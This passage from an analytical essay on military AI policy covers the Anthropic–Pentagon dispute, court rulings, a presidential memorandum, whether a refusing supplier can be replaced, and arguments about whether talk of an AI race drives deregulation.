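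Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, as Lin said explicitly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, criticised her ruling but agreed that a company may decline the government's business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. The cases therefore concern how far the government may punish a supplier for refusing, and they do not let a supplier impose a limit on a customer who rejects it.

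Trump's June memorandum extended the Pentagon's position to the rest of the national security agencies. They must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system their staff depend on, and they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people consider these rules a response to the Anthropic dispute.

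### Whether a firm that refuses is replaced

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban. After Google left Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon also continued the work with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir.

One firm's refusal does little to stop a weapon if other firms can supply the same thing. If four firms could do the job and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 24% of the time. The real chance may be lower, because a firm that sees its competitors accept has less reason to refuse.

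But Anthropic was not easy to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting, and he allowed six months for the changeover. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. An unusually good product gives a firm some bargaining power, but it also gives the government a stronger reason to coerce the firm, as the threat to compel supply showed.

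The refusal also did not affect most military uses of Claude. NOTUS reported that the model helped plan 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the American attack on Iran. Anthropic's two limits did not cover AI that proposes targets for people to approve, which is the use armies now rely on most.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon kept at least some of the limits that Anthropic had defended. The Lieber Institute notes that it refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Their value depends partly on how the contract refers to Directive 3000.09. If it refers to whatever policy is in force, the Pentagon can weaken the limit by rewriting the directive. If it fixes the 2023 version, OpenAI has more protection than its critics acknowledge.

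The Senate draft would ease this commercial pressure by limiting the customer, whichever firm supplied the software. Firms could also agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November, in an exchange that does not concern weapons, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies accept shared, evolving limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, offering to collaborate but expressing doubts about the proposed measure, which is how well a model predicts text.

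### Why public reasons do not reveal motive

Each of these decisions has several possible causes, and the people who made them had reasons to emphasise some over others. An executive who wants defence contracts may talk about democracy because it sounds better than revenue. An official who dislikes paperwork can argue that it helps China. Competition with China may also have influenced a decision without being mentioned. Hegseth may have said nothing about China in February because he thought an attack on a "woke" company would please his supporters more.

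Comparisons give limited evidence of how much competition shapes these decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same foreign competition and wanted the same customer, yet they acted differently in February 2026. Competition therefore did not determine what each firm did, though it may have pushed all of them in one direction. Two administrations facing the same rival also treated Directive 3000.09 differently, but the president was not the only thing that changed between 2023 and 2026. AI had improved enormously, and armies had learned from the war in Ukraine how useful drones are. Either change could lead a government to revise its policy without any thought of a race.

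The known cases are also a skewed sample. Companies make news when they drop a well-known pledge, but not when they quietly keep their limits. Journalists and courts also have far better access to American decisions than to Chinese or Russian ones. That difference in access may be why competition appears to loosen limits mainly in the United States.

Documents that officials did not write for the public would be better evidence. The Anthropic lawsuits produced some, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. The ones Judge Lin describes are about contract wording, Claude's reliability and bad publicity. They fit a dispute over control better than a panic about falling behind. But negotiators may not mention a fear that both sides take for granted.

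### Race talk as a cause of deregulation

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about an AI race does harm whether or not one exists. They said that if leaders describe AI as a contest with one winner, developers may cut corners on safety, and governments may find it harder to discuss the technology calmly with each other. Such rhetoric can also start an actual race.

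The stag hunt shows how that could happen. With the payoffs used earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too. Suppose each government puts that chance at 60%, and then a year of speeches about winning lowers it to 40%. Both now race, although neither government's aims have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the speeches would make no difference, because each state races whatever it expects the other to do.

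Abiri makes a narrower argument, in an article mostly about AI in general and not about weapons. He accepts that rivalry is a security problem and asks whether deregulation solves it. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it depends on three assumptions:

- **The lead will last.** Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country gives up safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears.
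- **Rules slow innovation.** He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies. He also cites research on environmental regulation, which found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- **Moving faster makes a country safer.** He answers that unregulated AI would spread tools for disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons to everyone, including the country's enemies.

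Abiri thinks the belief survives because it is useful to companies that want freedom from oversight and to politicians who want a simple story. In his speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and also warned of authoritarian regimes using AI for military purposes. Appeals to the AI race do not always succeed. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that America would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

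The reply is that the rivalry is real and that restraint by one side only shifts the advantage to the other. China openly announced its plan to lead in AI, and its armed forces are preparing for "intelligent warfare" whatever American politicians say. If the United States slowed down alone, China might not follow. Abiri's own figures can support this reply, since a country that leads by only two percent could lose its lead through a short delay. The figures also compare AI systems on tests, which are weak evidence of who has better weapons in the field.

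This reply is convincing about limits that make a weapon less effective, such as requiring a person to approve every target in a fast battle, but much less convincing about testing. An army that skips tests may get its drones sooner, but some of them will fail or attack the wrong side, which helps the enemy. Talking about military AI as a race tends to hide this difference because it makes every safeguard look like an advantage for the rival.

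The reply is also not an argument against limits that bind both sides. In the June memorandum, Trump told his officials to collect intelligence on foreign AI and share their findings with allies, but he did not tell them to find out what limits China might accept.
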